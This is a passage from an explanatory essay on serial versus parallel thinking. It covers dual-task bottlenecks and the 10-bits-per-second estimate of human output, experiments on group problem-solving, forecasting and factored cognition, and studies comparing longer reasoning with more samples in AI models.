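If $A$ and $C$ each take 100 milliseconds and $B$ takes 150 in both tasks, either task alone takes 350 milliseconds. When both stimuli appear together, the second response comes after 500 milliseconds. That is less than the 700 needed to do one task after the other, but more than the 350 needed if everything could overlap.

The model makes predictions that would not follow from a general shortage of mental effort. When people had to answer the first stimulus with three key presses instead of one, they took 489 milliseconds longer to finish, but the second response came only 64 milliseconds later. Making the second stimulus fainter delayed the second response less when the gap between stimuli was short, because people could do the extra perceptual work while they waited. Shuffling which key went with which stimulus made the second choice harder and added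 about 60 milliseconds at every gap. Retrieving a memory also had to wait, whereas recognising a familiar object did not.

Practice can greatly shorten the delay. In 1999 Van Selst, Ruthruff and Johnston trained six people for 36 sessions on a pair of tasks, one with spoken answers and the other with key presses. The delay fell from 353 milliseconds to about 40, and for one person it vanished. The participants may still have been making only one choice at a time. In the example above, cutting $B$ from 150 milliseconds to 50 reduces the delay from 150 to 50 with the bottleneck still in place. The researchers found that the remaining delays followed the pattern a bottleneck would produce.

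Some psychologists think that people do two tasks in turn because this finishes one sooner without delaying the other. If two choices each need 150 milliseconds of full attention, a person who makes them in turn finishes one at 150 milliseconds and the other at 300, while someone who splits attention equally finishes both at 300. Serial processing could therefore be a sensible strategy even for a brain that can work on both tasks at once. In support of this, *On the Optimality of Serial and Parallel Processing* reports that people seem to shift towards parallel processing when short gaps between the tasks become more likely.

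Pashler tried to separate the two explanations by telling people to give both tasks equal weight. Most still finished one task well before the other, in either order, and the rest held back one answer and gave both together. In another experiment, people responded to ten letters in a row by the same rule and could see each letter in advance. They perceived the next letter while still busy with the previous one, but chose only one response at a time. The bottleneck therefore can't be explained by having to prepare two different rules. The evidence favours a real limit on making unpractised choices, with some freedom in how people schedule them.

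### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, which the journal *Neuron* published, put a number on how little gets through. They measured behaviour by how much it reduces uncertainty about what a person will do, counting only differences that matter to the task:

$$I=H(A)-H(A\mid C).$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about a person's next action, and $H(A\mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the task and everything that came before are known. An expert typist makes about ten keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. This estimate excludes variation in how hard the typist strikes each key.

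Other skills gave similar rates. A champion memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or almost 18 bits per second, and a record for memorising binary digits works out at 5 bits per second. Another champion inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfold, taking in about 12 bits per second. The inspection required no moves, so slow hands do not seem to explain the low rates. Some entries in Zheng and Meister's table are several times higher, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech, so "about 10" is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

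A single light-sensitive cone cell can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion, more than 100 million times the typist's output. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets the cones' full capacity against an output with all its predictable parts removed. Counting every keystroke as a free choice among 30 keys would raise the output to about 50 bits per second, but the cones' capacity would still be more than ten million times larger.

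Critics have mostly objected to what the number leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a far higher rate, but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, measured ten times a second. This calculation treats each group's position as independent of the other groups' positions and of its own position a moment earlier, so the result is much too high for ordinary movement.

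The measured rate of speech also depends on the level of description. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits per second for its sounds and 13 for its words. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that the figure of 10 bits per second covers high-level choices but not their execution. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube is a single choice, but carrying it out takes dozens of fine adjustments by the fingers, muscles and spinal cord. Jiang also notes that people might form plans internally at a faster rate that doesn't show in their behaviour, but that nobody has measured this.

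Zheng and Meister trace much of the gap to an "outer" brain that handles the senses and muscles in parallel and an "inner" brain that makes decisions one at a time. The first visual area of the cortex has about 10,000 modules, each processing its own patch of the scene. But chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, while Stockfish can search with hundreds of threads.

A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain why a person can follow only one train of thought at a time. A realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and the front part of the human cortex has enough for 5,000 fruit fly brains. The reason may be that brains evolved to steer a body that can go only one way at a time, or that the neurons are taken up by switching between thousands of small tasks a day. Two people can follow two independent trains of thought, but billions of extra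 neurons have not given one person that ability.

### What a larger brain adds

People with larger brains do somewhat better on cognitive tests, on average. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave and colleagues, 2019) compared brain scans and test scores for 13,608 British adults and found a correlation of 0.19 after allowing for age, sex, height and social background. In 2022, Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 86 studies with over 26,000 participants, and most reasonable ways of combining them gave correlations in the mid-0.20s. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly a tenth) larger than average would be expected to score three or four points higher on the usual IQ scale.

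That figure cannot be converted into a marginal return, because IQ scores rank people rather than measure an amount of thinking. It also doesn't isolate parallel capacity, since brain volume includes wiring, blood vessels and supporting cells as well as neurons. The genes, food and health that enlarge a brain may improve it in other ways, and a larger brain might do better because it remembers more or has more stages of processing. But short tests measure ability imprecisely, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is.

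Differences between species are much larger but harder to interpret. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Its cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion, compared with 11.5 to 16 billion in a human's. Humans do not have the most cortical neurons either, since long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion.

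Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but Jiang reports that the timing of their rhythms hardly changed, perhaps because a few thick, fast fibres made up for the longer distances. Larger brains therefore gained parallel capacity without an obvious change in serial speed, as a test of parallel processing would require. But their internal organisation changed too, as did the animals' bodies and ways of life. Humans also learn from what millions of others have worked out, so their achievements are a poor measure of what one brain can do. These differences complicate arguments, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's about AI, that infer the returns to computing power from brain evolution.

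Measuring how much information different animals' behavior carries per second would help, but hardly anyone has tried. Zheng and Meister found no measurement for a whole fly, so they calculated one from recordings of a tethered fly that tried to turn with a moving scene. Its steering carried 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in its visual system conveys about the same motion.

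## Experiments with groups of people

How much people gain from working in a group depends first on how the task combines their work. The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks on this basis in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972).

In what Steiner called an additive task, such as a tug-of-war, the group's result is the sum of what its members contribute. In a disjunctive task, such as the puzzle of the jealous husbands crossing a river, the group needs only one right answer, so it can do as well as its best member. In a conjunctive task everyone has to succeed, so climbers on one rope go at the pace of the slowest. Steiner's other types were compensatory tasks, where averaging cancels members' errors, and discretionary tasks, where members choose how to combine their work. He also distinguished tasks that people can divide from tasks they can't. *Task performance*, a set of teaching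 notes from the University of Oregon, illustrates this with a river trip, where people can divide the work of packing the rafts but not of lifting a boat.

Suppose that ability at some task follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. On average, groups could then achieve the following:

| Members | Additive (sum) | Disjunctive (best) | Conjunctive (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
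| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 300 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

Steiner called this the group's potential productivity. Its actual productivity is the potential minus process loss, which includes poor coordination and people trying less hard. Latané, Williams and Harkins separated the two in a 1979 experiment that asked students to shout. In groups of six, each person made about 36 per cent as much noise as when alone. When students only believed that five others were shouting with them, each made 74 per cent as much. Reduced effort therefore explained about two-fifths of the loss, and bad timing and interfering sounds explained the rest.

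Steiner's equation has a term for losses but none for gains. If it were complete, no group could beat its best member on a disjunctive task.

### Can a group beat its best member?

Some groups perform better than the best individuals. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues asked people to work out a secret code that matched ten letters to the numbers 0 to 9. On each trial, they proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. According to Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals*, 760 students took part, alone or in groups of two to five.

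Groups of three, four and five solved the code in fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Like Lorge and Solomon's formula, this comparison accounts for the chance that a group includes a good solver. The groups also proposed more complex sums, which can reveal more. For example, adding all ten letters always gives 45, so the answer immediately identifies the letters for 4 and 5.

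Pairs did no better than two people working separately, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. The Psychologist quotes the researchers as calling three-person groups "a more efficient use of human and logistic resources". Wiley and Jensen (2006) used a similar puzzle in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* and also found that groups of three beat both pairs and the best of three individuals. Laughlin counted trials, though, and a group that discusses every sum may need fewer trials and still take longer.

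Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, did measure time. They gave 196 groups of three and 234 individuals a set of problems about assigning students to rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and solvers had to maximize the total value while obeying rules about who could live near whom. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. Everyone had already solved some problems alone, so the researchers could compare each group with one person chosen from three similar people, either at random or for their past scores, speed or efficiency.

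At every level of difficulty, groups scored higher than the randomly chosen person but slightly lower than the person with the best past scores. Their speed depended on the problem. On the hardest problems, they were as fast as the fastest person and earned more points per minute than anyone the manager could have picked. On the easiest problems, they earned fewer points per minute than any of the three people picked for their records.

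The timing data may explain this. Groups began sooner, and on hard problems they reached their best solution sooner. They then lost time by exploring further and agreeing on what to submit. This loss was about the same for every problem, while the time saved grew with difficulty. Suppose a group finds its best solution in 80 per cent of the time a person needs but takes an extra 40 seconds to agree on it. The group would finish 16 seconds later than the person on a two-minute problem and 32 seconds earlier on a six-minute one. Groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found 14 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the best scorers. Software that saves the best attempt would help groups avoid this.

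"Efficiency" here means points per minute of elapsed time. A group of three that finishes in the same time as the fastest individual uses three times as much labour. A manager with a fixed wage budget therefore still gets more from one good solver, even on the hardest problems.

The result also doesn't extend to every task. *The Task Space*, a study in *Management Science*, assigned 1,231 people to work alone, in threes or in sixes on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93 per cent of conditions, but they beat the best of the same number of people working alone in only 26 per cent. Depending on the task, groups ranged from three times worse than that person to 60 per cent better. Harder versions again favoured groups in the room problem, but made them do relatively worse in Whac-a-Mole, a game of quick reactions.

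The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could show that an answer was correct. Groups did well at unscrambling words and badly at moral dilemmas. Making words from a set of letters and writing an advertisement both take creativity, but groups beat their best member only at making words, since anyone can check a word but people can keep disagreeing about an advertisement. Groups also had an advantage on tasks that divide into parts. These findings support two of the conditions Bostrom proposed for collectives, but more weakly than the size of the experiment suggests, because the researchers did not vary these features one at a time and had only 20 tasks to separate the effects of the 24 features they rated.

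When asked to think of ways to sort foods into categories, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as their best member would have alone. But since the groups had three or six members, the same people could have produced more in total by working separately.

In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2023) studied a task without feedback. They had 195 people classify wildlife photographs from a national park in Mozambique, first alone for half an hour and then for 45 minutes, either alone or in pairs that had to agree. Some had trained on antelopes, the animals shown in the second stage, and others on a wider mix of animals.

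People who worked alone were faster. On four of the five questions about each photograph, such as how many animals it showed, pairs and individuals did not clearly differ in accuracy. They did differ on the fifth and hardest question, which was to name the species from 52 possible answers. On that question, people with general training gained accuracy from working with an antelope-trained partner. Pairing two antelope-trained people did not help. Their accuracy had risen 24 per cent by the end, compared with 41 per cent for antelope-trained people working alone. The benefit for mixed pairs is plausible, but it is one positive result among many comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust their statistics for the number of comparisons.

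### Teams of up to 32

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) tested much larger teams. It recreated the work of volunteers who mapped the damage from a typhoon in the Philippines in 2012. Teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 people had an hour to go through 1,567 tweets, pick out reports of damage, and record what had happened and where. Team members could chat, edit each other's entries and organise themselves as they liked. The researchers scored each map on a combination of precision (the share of its reports that were right) and recall (the share of 49 known events that it included).

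Bigger teams made better maps, although many members of large teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate. The improvement appeared to level off as teams grew, but with only 47 teams in all, and four at each of the three largest sizes, the levelling off was not statistically significant. Scores never fell as teams grew, contrary to what Fred Brooks's warning about adding people to late software projects would suggest. The largest teams did about as well in one hour as the original 18 to 32 volunteers had done in twelve, though the two settings differed in several ways.

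People put in less effort in large teams. Members of the biggest teams did about 30 per cent less than people working alone, even though their pay depended partly on their own activity. They also spent about half as much time classifying events, and more time hiding irrelevant tweets, which takes only a click. But they worked together more, with over twice as many people contributing to the average event.

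To see which effect was stronger, the researchers built imaginary teams by pooling the reports of people who had worked alone. These did better than real teams at small sizes, but their scores peaked at around eight person-hours and then fell. Real teams of 16 or more averaged 0.535, compared with 0.348 for imaginary teams of similar size. The imaginary teams found more of the events but scored worse because each additional person also added wrong reports, which nobody removed.

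Some of the apparent benefit of teamwork therefore comes from having an editor. The imaginary teams might have caught up if one person had spent an hour merging their separate reports and deleting mistakes. The experiment did not test this arrangement, which would keep most of the work parallel and need little communication.

### Constant, occasional or no contact

A group that communicates can spread a good idea quickly, but it can also settle on that idea too soon. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, 2012) tested this trade-off in 256 online games, each with 16 players. Players searched a hidden landscape for the best place to drill for oil, and each saw the results of a few others. Groups that shared information did better on average than people searching independently. Networks that spread information quickly also beat slower ones, although earlier theory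 had predicted the reverse for problems that need a lot of exploration.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite in 16 competitions among data scientists trying to improve statistical models. The slower networks produced better solutions on average, and their best solutions were also better. Their participants switched only to solutions better than their own, whereas Mason and Watts's players chose freely when to copy and when to explore. That may explain the disagreement, but the tasks differed too, so neither experiment supports a general rule about how much a group should communicate.

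In a 2018 experiment, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer varied the timing of contact instead. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of cities. Members of some groups could see each other's latest routes in every round, some only in certain rounds, and some never. Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes, but groups without contact found the shortest route more often. Groups with occasional contact did well on both measures. Their routes improved most in the rounds when members saw each other's work after working apart.

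Suppose three people work without contact and their solutions vary with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the three is 0.85 above the average. If constant contact raises the average by 0.5 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.3, the best is only 0.75 above the original average. So contact helps a group whose members must each use their own solution, but harms a group that can pick out the best one. Anyone can measure the length of a route, so this task suited independent work. In Mao and colleagues' mapping task, by contrast, people could correct a wrong report only through contact.

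### The collective intelligence factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general intelligence factor. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor for groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgements. One factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores in the first study, and it predicted how well groups did on a further task. It was only weakly related to the members' average or highest intelligence. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, when they took more equal turns in conversation, and when more of them were women.

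This would mean that choosing team members who work well together matters more than choosing clever ones. Bates and Gupta disputed that in 2017, after three studies with 312 people. In their data, individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect. In the same year, Credé and Howardson reanalysed earlier results and questioned whether a single factor exists. They argued that a few groups that make little effort on any task could create the appearance of one.

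Woolley and two colleagues disputed Credé and Howardson's analysis in a published reply. In 2021, Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how groups worked together predicted it better than their members' skill did. This is much more evidence than the critics had, and it makes a general factor of some kind likely. But the evidence comes largely from the team that proposed the factor, and measures of how well a group works together partly reflect how well it is performing. The importance of individual ability is still less certain than the 2010 results suggested.

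*The Insensitive Ruins It All* used the same kind of test and also measured how well each member could read emotions. The lowest score in a group predicted its collective intelligence, while the average did not. If that holds up, working together is partly a conjunctive task in Steiner's sense, and each new member raises the chance of including someone who makes cooperation harder for everyone.

The factor ranks groups against each other, so it doesn't measure whether a group is worth its cost. A group could outperform all other groups on every task and still do worse than its best member working alone.

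### Factored cognition

Most of these experiments put small groups of strangers together for an hour or less. *The Task Space* notes that laboratory tasks are short, self-contained and require minimal training, which is rarely true of tasks at work. The laboratory tasks may also not be very hard. In *Better together?*, a later study with a room assignment task, participants rated the mental load of the difficult version at around 5 out of 9.

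Short experiments probably understate what teams gain from specialising. The real typhoon volunteers belonged to an organisation that took several years to develop separate teams for monitoring, locating and verifying reports. Short experiments also leave out a drawback of long projects, where newcomers have to learn what the others already know.

According to the factored cognition hypothesis, strangers can do hard thinking together by splitting it into small pieces, even if each person works only briefly and never sees the whole problem. Someone who receives a question can answer it or pass simpler questions on to others, who can do the same. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea as part of a plan for supervising AI systems on problems too hard for any one person to check.

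If each person works for 15 minutes and everyone above the bottom level sends questions to ten new people at once, a tree with four levels below the first person contains 11,111 people and about 2,800 hours of work. They could finish in 75 minutes, ignoring the time to pass messages. If most hard problems fitted such a tree, their serial depth would be far smaller than the years that people spend on them suggest. The hypothesis is weaker than that, since it also allows a person to wait for one answer before asking the next question, which saves no time.

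Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran relay experiments in which programmers took turns at a mathematical programming puzzle. Each had ten minutes and saw only the code and notes that earlier programmers had left. The experiments tested whether notes can replace one person's memory. Because the programmers worked one after another, the relay could not have beaten a good programmer working alone.

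The relay's weak point is the handover. If reading the notes takes three minutes and writing new ones takes two, only half of each ten-minute turn is spent on the puzzle. A problem that would take one person two hours then needs 24 people and four hours. Longer problems need longer notes, and the relay stops making progress once the notes take a full turn to read. A programmer's half-formed sense of which approach will work is especially hard to write down. Ought never showed that a series of strangers could match one person who keeps the whole problem in mind.

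In 2019 Ought turned to the easier question of whether people can judge someone else's answer when each of them sees only a small part. Participants evaluated short arguments about film reviews, each seeing one step of an argument without the review or the other steps. They caught some invalid arguments by finding implausible steps, but they often disagreed about whether a step was sound, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

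Small error rates compound in such a scheme. If a checker wrongly rejects one sound step in ten, a sound argument with ten steps passes only 35 per cent of the time. Taking a majority vote of five checkers on each step would raise that to 92 per cent if their mistakes were independent, which is unlikely when the step is ambiguous.

Ought later focused on Elicit, a research tool in which language models do many of the small tasks. The experiments with people neither confirmed nor refuted the hypothesis. They covered only a few kinds of problem, and dividing the work differently might have produced better results. But they give no reason to expect that many brief contributions can replace one person's sustained attention.

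### How many forecasters are enough

Pooling forecasts needs much less coordination, because people can work separately and somebody else can average their numbers. The best-known early example used estimates rather than forecasts. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the middle of 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair was within 1 per cent of the true weight.

An average is safer than a vote. Let $f_i$ be the forecast of person $i$, $\bar f$ the average of $n$ forecasts, and $\theta$ the outcome. Then

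$$(\bar f-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts. Suppose three people give an event chances of 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, while the average forecast of 70 per cent has a squared error of 0.09. The spread cannot be negative, so the average forecast's squared error is never higher than the forecasters' average squared error. Adding people at random from the same population also never raises the average forecast's expected squared error, whereas a larger group's vote can be less accurate than a single voter's.

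The improvement shrinks fast because forecasters read the same news, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, averaging three forecasts cuts the typical error by 27 per cent, averaging ten cuts it by 39 per cent, and averaging a hundred cuts it by 45 per cent, about the most possible with any number. Robin Hogarth made a more general calculation in 1978 and concluded that groups of 8 to 12 are close to the best possible in a wide range of circumstances.

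Choosing forecasters carefully can help more than adding more of them. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) examined 90 sets of past judgements, many of them economic forecasts. They ranked people by a sign of ability, such as recent accuracy, and averaged the judgements of only the top five. This worked well in most settings and was safer than relying on the person with the best record, who may have been lucky.

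Larger groups can make worse decisions, as PsyPost's *Smaller groups exhibit more accurate decision making* explains in an account of research by Albert Kao and Iain Couzin, who study animal groups. In a large group, information that everybody shares can outweigh what individuals notice themselves. Suppose each member of a group follows a shared clue 60 per cent of the time and a private clue the rest of the time. The shared clue is right 60 per cent of the time and private clues are right 70 per cent of the time. One member alone is then right 64 per cent of the time, and a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time. A very large group follows the shared clue, so it is right only 60 per cent of the time.

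Discussion can make a group's estimates more accurate than averaging alone. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment with a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires, who estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Some then discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers, from 20 people, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of original estimates.

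## Experiments on one AI model: longer reasoning against more samples

Groups and individuals differ in more than size, as do large and small brains. With an AI model, researchers can vary how it uses computation while keeping everything else fixed. They can give the same trained model the same question and the same number of tokens, to use on either one long line of reasoning or many short attempts.

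Test-time compute is the computing power that a trained model uses while answering. Researchers use more of it in sequence by training the model to write a longer chain of thought (the reasoning before its answer), asking it to revise its answer several times, or replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with "Wait". They use more of it in parallel by collecting independent answers and choosing one by a vote or with a verifier.

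Two papers from 2024, both on short tasks, started much of this work. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues showed that drawing more answers from a fixed model steadily raises the chance that at least one is right. Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra test-time compute can outperform a larger one when both do the same amount of arithmetic.

### One long chain against hundreds of short ones

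In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) built problems on which it takes exponentially many short chains of thought to match one long one. The model gets a starting point, two possible destinations and a shuffled list of links between numbered points. Only one destination can be reached from the start, and the model has to find out which.

In the simplest version, the links form two separate paths. Suppose each path has 100 links and each reasoning step reveals the neighbours of one point. With 99 steps, the model can always find the answer. With 49 steps or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, whatever method it uses. A vote among a million reasoning chains this short is also right only half the time.

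Another version is more like a maze. From each junction, a short route of three links and a long route of five lead to the next junction, and a third road is a dead end. The model can't tell them apart in advance. A chain with only enough room for the shortest way through has to guess right at every junction. It has three roads to choose from at the first junction and four at each later one, because the unused route from the previous junction also ends there. With $d$ sections, its chance of success is

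$$\frac{1}{3\times 4^{\,d-1}}.$$

For five sections, this chance is 1 in 768. The shortest path has 16 points, so short chains would have to list about 12,000 points on average before one succeeded, even with a perfect verifier. A single chain that can go back and try another path needs to visit at most 51 points. Adding a section quadruples the number of short chains needed but raises the long chain's maximum by only ten points.

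Small models trained on such mazes behaved much as the formula predicts. One that had learned to search and recover from wrong turns solved the five-section mazes perfectly, while one that had learned only from shortest routes solved none on its first try. Three general-purpose models with about 32 billion parameters needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance on a two-section maze, and with fewer tokens, extra votes barely helped.

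These results depend on the short attempts being isolated from each other. A team whose members shared their findings could double the distance covered with each round, as in the parallel method for running totals, and would reach the end of a thousand-link path in about ten rounds. The problem is therefore in NC, and the exponential gap is between one long chain and many short ones combined only by a final vote.

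### Tasks with a threshold

Mirtaheri and colleagues use the maze as a stand-in for multi-step reasoning. The most similar real tasks are probably those in which someone has to follow a trail without knowing which branch matters, and in which an attempt that stops halfway is almost useless. Examples are tracing a wrong number back through a large program and finding out who ultimately owns a chain of holding companies.

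*SEAR* (2026) found a similar threshold in robotics. It compared one long session by an AI agent with the best of three sessions, each a third as long. On simulated tasks with hidden faults, an agent running Claude Opus first succeeded after a median of 28 minutes, but the short sessions ended after 20 minutes. The long session scored 66 points higher than the best short one. Averaged over all five families of tasks, four models gained between 14.5 and 31.9 points from the long session. GPT-5.6-sol, the only model whose first success usually came within a short session, gained 2.9.

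For the same reason, it can be a mistake to give up on a run that is going badly. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested 56 schemes for abandoning coding runs after 20,000 tokens and starting again with the rest of a 75,000-token budget. All of them solved fewer problems and used more tokens than letting the runs continue. Between 91 and 100 per cent of runs needed more than the 55,000 tokens left after a restart.

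Averaged over many tasks, such thresholds can produce a smooth curve. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, reports that each doubling of the tokens allowed in one run adds about the same number of percentage points to agents' overall success rates. On any one task, the number of tokens needed varies fairly little between runs. If a task takes between 800,000 and 1.2 million tokens, for example, ten runs of 500,000 will all fail and one run of 1.2 million will succeed. Because the curve is an average over tasks, it doesn't show whether a particular task needs a longer run or another try.

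### Equal budgets, different winners

Many tasks have no such threshold, and a short attempt has a fair chance of success. Comparisons at equal compute then give conflicting results.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) tested a Qwen3 model on hard science questions with budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. Repeatedly refining one answer beat voting among separate answers at every budget, by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found a smaller advantage in competitive programming. With 160,000 tokens, refinement scored about 0.49 and parallel attempts about 0.45, but the parallel attempts finished sooner. The best results came from running up to 16 parallel threads, each with 16 rounds of checking and revision. This kept improving the score after more rounds alone had stopped helping.

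Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, got the opposite result with Llama 3.1, an older model without special training in reasoning. Voting helped, but the model did worse when it criticised and revised its own answers than when it answered once, even though revising took more compute. The studies differ in their models, questions and prompts, so it is hard to say why their results conflict. Training may be part of the reason, since a model has to learn when to change an answer.

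A separate critic can make revision work without that training. In *Scalability of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Scientific Code Generation*, one copy of DeepSeek-V3 wrote code and another criticised it. With an equal compute budget, the pair outperformed DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length. More elaborate teams did little better than the pair.

The best mix can also change with the compute budget. *WybeCoder* (2026), which had agents write programs along with proofs that they were correct, found that the best split between more turns and more attempts depended on the total compute available. Mirtaheri and colleagues likewise suggest that once chains are long enough, extra samples help more than making the chains longer still, though in their tests of a small model, longer chains did better at every total budget.

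Longer reasoning chains are sometimes less accurate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found several competition maths problems on which accuracy rose as the reasoning got longer, then fell. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared chains that a model had written for the same question. The shortest was more likely to be right than the longest, by up to 34.5 percentage points.

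This doesn't prove that cutting a chain short would improve its answer. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case the extra length didn't cause the error. The finding is still useful to someone who runs several chains at once, because the first ones to finish are the most likely to be right.

### Voting, debate and a larger model

Wunderlich and colleagues also compared ways of combining several copies of one model. In a debate, the copies answer, read each other's answers, revise their own and vote. In a mixture of agents, several copies propose answers, each copy in the next layer combines all the proposals into a new one, and one last copy writes the final answer. The researchers used a thousand questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and measured compute as estimated running time.

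| Method | Best set-up tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, 70-billion-parameter model | One answer | 64.3% |
| Voting, same model | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate, same model | 4 agents | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents, same model | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |
| Any method, 8-billion-parameter model | Various | Below 53% |

With comparable budgets of up to about 20 times the compute for one chain, debate beat voting by 1.3 percentage points and the mixture of agents beat it by 2.7. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points, but the methods answered the same questions, so the margins on the differences between them are probably smaller. Debate and the mixture of agents each had two settings to adjust, while voting had only one, so they had more chances to score well by luck. Their advantage over voting is probably real, but it could easily be smaller than reported.

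Using about 20 times the compute raised accuracy only from 64.3 to 71.4 per cent, and most of that gain came from the first fivefold increase. The average marginal return was about 0.035, which means each doubling of compute multiplied the share of correct answers by about 1.02 on average. Accuracy on easy questions had little room to improve and rose from 94.4 to 96.6 per cent, while on the hardest it roughly doubled, from 8.4 to 17.4 per cent.

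Model size made a bigger difference. The smaller Llama model's accuracy never reached 53 per cent, even in set-ups that used more compute than a single chain from the larger one. When the two sizes were mixed, using the large model for the final answer did not make up for weak proposals from small models. Accuracy was 52.9 per cent in that arrangement and 69.6 per cent with the sizes reversed.

This seems to contradict Snell and colleagues, who compared models by arithmetic alone, whereas Wunderlich and colleagues also counted the time needed to move a model's weights from memory. They cite later work which found that counting only arithmetic makes small models look better than they should. They also stored the weights at low precision, which may have hurt the small model more. Their comparison leaves out the cost of training the larger model, which matters to a laboratory deciding whether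 to build one but hardly to a customer choosing between existing models.

### The verification gap

The verification gap is the difference between how often at least one of an agent's attempts is right and how often the agent chooses a right one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for ten agents on 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning and software tool use. With four attempts instead of one, the share of tasks with at least one success rose by about half on average.

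The agents' average score was about 35 per cent. If an agent's attempts were independent, repeated attempts would have more than doubled that score, so the attempts evidently tend to fail on the same tasks.

The agents then lost much of even this gain because they often failed to identify the successful attempt. Li and colleagues had them judge each attempt separately, compare attempts in pairs, or take a vote. All three methods did worse than a perfect verifier would have, and some results got worse as the number of attempts grew. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally worked less well than letting models judge their own attempts. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can follow its own way of working more easily. The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may be better judges.

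A verifier that makes mistakes puts a ceiling on what more attempts can do. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right, and $f$ the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. If it accepts every right attempt and the user takes the first one accepted, the chance that this answer is right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Suppose that 1 per cent of attempts are right and the verifier accepts 1 per cent of wrong ones. A hundred attempts then give a right answer about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent with a perfect verifier, and more attempts can never raise the rate above about 50 per cent. With the same verifier, a model that is right on 30 per cent of attempts can reach up to 98 per cent. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in 2024 about programming, where wrong code can pass all its tests. A weak model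 with an unreliable verifier may therefore never catch up with a stronger one, however many attempts it makes.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, show how much results depend on which attempt the system keeps. They used records of agents working for hours on two sets of engineering tasks where every submission gets a score, and calculated how different rules would have performed. Starting a new run whenever an agent quit early would have added 4.4 points on one set and 3.5 on the other if the system kept the best-scoring submission. If it kept the last attempt instead, restarting would have scored 7.7 and 8.6 points lower than a single run.

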